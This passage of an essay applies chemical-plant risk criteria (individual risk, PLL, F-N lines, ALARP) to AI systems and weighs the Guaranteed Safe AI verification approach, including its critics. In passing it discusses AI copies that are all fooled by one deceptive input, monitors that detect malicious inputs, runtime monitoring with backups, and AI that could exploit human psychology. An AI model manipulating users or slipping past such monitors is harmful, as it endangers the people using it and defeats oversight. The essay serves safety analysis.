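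Choosing *L* is difficult. If *L* rises in proportion to the number of users, it only limits the average user's risk, as the American nuclear safety goals do. If *L* is fixed at 0.075 expected deaths a year, the level HSE used for the riskiest chemical sites, then a product with a billion users must keep their average risk below 1 in 13 billion a year, which is far stricter than anything governments require of cars.

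A PLL limit may work better as a trigger for the ALARP duty than as an absolute limit. At HSE's 2008 value for preventing a death, preventing the 1,000 deaths a year would be worth £1.65 billion a year. A company whose system exceeded *L* would have to show that it had spent in proportion to that figure on making the system safer, or that no further improvement was available at a reasonable cost. A verifier can calculate the PLL, but people would have to judge whether the company had spent enough.

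### Copies, companies and industries

A chemical site has a physical boundary, though its owner can weaken a societal limit by selling a tank so that its risk is counted separately. An AI model has no such boundary, since the same model may run in a hospital, a bank and a power station at once, as millions of copies that can all fail in the same way.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that two independent safeguards are much better than one. If each fails 1 time in 1,000, both will fail only 1 time in a million. But two copies of one model are not independent, because a message that deceives one copy will probably deceive the other. The chance that both fail may therefore be close to 1 in 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several different models to detect malicious inputs, which helps only to the extent that the models really differ.

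The three limits also behave differently when companies add up their results. A person's total risk from ten AI systems is at most the sum of the ten separate risks. So a regulator that wants a total of at most 1 in a million can give each system a tenth of that and let each company prove its own part. The regulator can divide the PLL in the same way.

The F-N line can't be applied to each AI system separately. Suppose two companies each run a system that would kill 40 people in a certain kind of attack, and the chance of an attack on each is 1 in 1,000 a year. Both systems pass a criterion that starts at 50 deaths. But if one attacker can use the same trick on both at once, 80 people die in a single event.

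There is a safe way to divide the limit, but it is expensive. If *J* companies cause *n* deaths between them in one event, at least one of them must have caused *n* ÷ *J* or more. So:

F(*n*) ≤ F₁(*n* ÷ *J*) + F₂(*n* ÷ *J*) + … + F_J(*n* ÷ *J*)

For an industry of ten companies to meet HSE's criterion that accidents killing 50 or more people happen no more than once in 5,000 years, each company would have to show that it would cause five or more deaths in a single event less than once in 50,000 years. A joint world model covering all ten would allow a less strict test, but the companies would have to share information about their weaknesses.

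The societal limit should therefore apply to the largest unit that one fault can affect. For a flaw in a model, that unit is the model and every product that uses it, whichever company runs the product. For a trick that works on several companies' models, the unit is the whole industry. Only a regulator could set an industry-wide limit and divide it among the companies.

### If everyone would die

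An individual risk limit also caps the risk of human extinction, which some researchers worry advanced AI could cause. An event that kills everyone kills any particular person, so its probability can't be higher than that person's risk. HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public therefore caps the yearly chance of extinction from the activity it covers. The Dutch limit would cap it at 1 in a million. To cap the risk from AI as a whole, the limit would have to cover the whole industry, since ten companies at 1 in a million each could together reach 1 in 100,000.

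HSE's societal criterion gives a much smaller number. If it is extended at a slope of −1 from 50 deaths to 8 billion, it allows a frequency of about 1 in 800 billion a year. The Dutch line, with its slope of −2, would allow about 1 in 64 sextillion (6.4 × 10²²) a year.

Neither number is likely to mean much. HSE warned that its criterion might not suit even a burst dam. A rate of 1 in 800 billion a year means one event in about 180 times the age of the Earth. Nobody could test such a claim, and the accuracy of any estimate would depend almost entirely on whether the world model was right.

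The British figure does follow from a simple principle, though. Because HSE's line has a slope of −1, it allows any single possible accident, whatever its size, one expected death in a hundred years. An extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, which the individual limit would allow, amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year. A regulator who thinks a death counts the same in any accident therefore can't treat the individual limit as sufficient for extinction risk, even if 1 in a trillion is impossible to verify.

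Zamalloa-Chion argues that many people are too comfortable with chances of human extinction far above the limits that protect individuals. A developer who accepts a 1 in 100 chance of extinction in a year exposes everybody alive to a risk 100 times HSE's limit for a member of the public. This comparison doesn't require anyone to believe a tiny probability estimate. Zamalloa-Chion also doesn't want AI companies to offer clever arguments that the chance of doom is 1 in 10 billion, or regulators to ask for such numbers.

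For the largest events, a specification could use a cut-off like Hong Kong's vertical line at 1,000 deaths, so the verifier would have to show that no sequence of events in the world model leads to extinction. Another option is a rule about causes, such as the safety goal Ziosi and colleagues give as an example, "no single failure shall cause loss of life." A similar rule for extinction could require several independent barriers, which engineers can test separately. Neither rule requires calculating a probability of 1 in a trillion, but both still depend on the world model including every important path to disaster.

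### Could any world model support the proof?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, thinks advocates of these methods claim too much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that even a small AI model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. He also says the framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend that time working out directly what might go wrong.

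Hatfield-Dodds's example is a proposal, by two of Dalrymple's co-authors in another paper, that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that what they make is safe for humans. He says this would require a thousand years' progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues include a similar idea among their examples, along with an easier one, a proof that a machine can't make certain known pathogens. The easier proof is plausible because it only needs a list of those pathogens, but the list wouldn't protect anyone against a pathogen that nobody had thought of. Risk assessments of petrol depots before Buncefield had a similar gap, because they left out the kind of explosion that happened there.

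Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a less certain model gives a weaker guarantee. In their formula, if the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a plan that is safe in the model over *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Under the formula, guaranteeing an individual limit of 1 in a million over 365 daily steps would require ε to be below about 1 in 365 million. This rests on the cautious assumption that every error in the model could be fatal. If only one error in 1,000 would put a given person in mortal danger, ε could be 1,000 times higher. But someone would have to justify the 1-in-1,000 figure as well, and nobody has that much confidence in a model of anything as complicated as a city.

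They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would itself show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a verifier has to limit the chance of every plan that might work, and that may take far more knowledge than an attacker needs to find one that does.

Their third reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. Experience with chemical plants partly supports this. Seeing the seven teams' assumptions about the ammonia plant helped the organisers find out why the results differed, but it didn't make the estimates accurate.

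The definition of guaranteed safe AI also makes the demanding requirement that the world model cover every relevant effect. Koessler and colleagues expect simpler models of how an AI system might cause harm to cover only a few important scenarios at first. A system verified against such a model would have a guarantee only for those scenarios.

A formal safety specification can itself contain probabilities of harm, as Martinez Suñe pointed out online in reply to a critic who mistakenly thought the approach's advocates were promising a failure rate of zero. The limits on individual and societal risk are specifications of this kind.

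People are the hardest part of the world to model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from within the group that wrote the original paper, says the approach is for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to directly because they could exploit human psychology. A commenter on the reply asked how anyone could build a model certain to include every way a person might react. If the model allows for every reaction, it must allow that any conversation could drive any user to suicide, and then no chatbot can pass an individual limit. Another passage in the comments called the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible" and argued that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

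Monitoring is still useful because the guarantee holds only if the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching for signs that the model has become wrong and keeping a simple backup system ready to take over. Similarly, gas alarms are useful in a chemical plant because even a good risk assessment can be wrong.

The difficulty of modelling people suggests verifying the two limits by different methods. If a group of users goes a year without a death caused by the system, then by a common statistical rule their average yearly risk is below three divided by the size of the group, with 95% confidence. A group of 30,000 high-risk users is therefore enough to test for an average risk below HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000. Investigators would have to identify which deaths the system caused, and restart the test after any large change to the model. They would also have to choose the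 group carefully, since a few people in it could be at much higher risk than the average.

The same rule doesn't help with large accidents. To show that an event with 50 deaths happens less than once in 5,000 years, a regulator would need about 15,000 years without one. Evidence that a system meets the societal limit has to come from a model of what could go wrong, whether or not a verifier can use that model in a proof.
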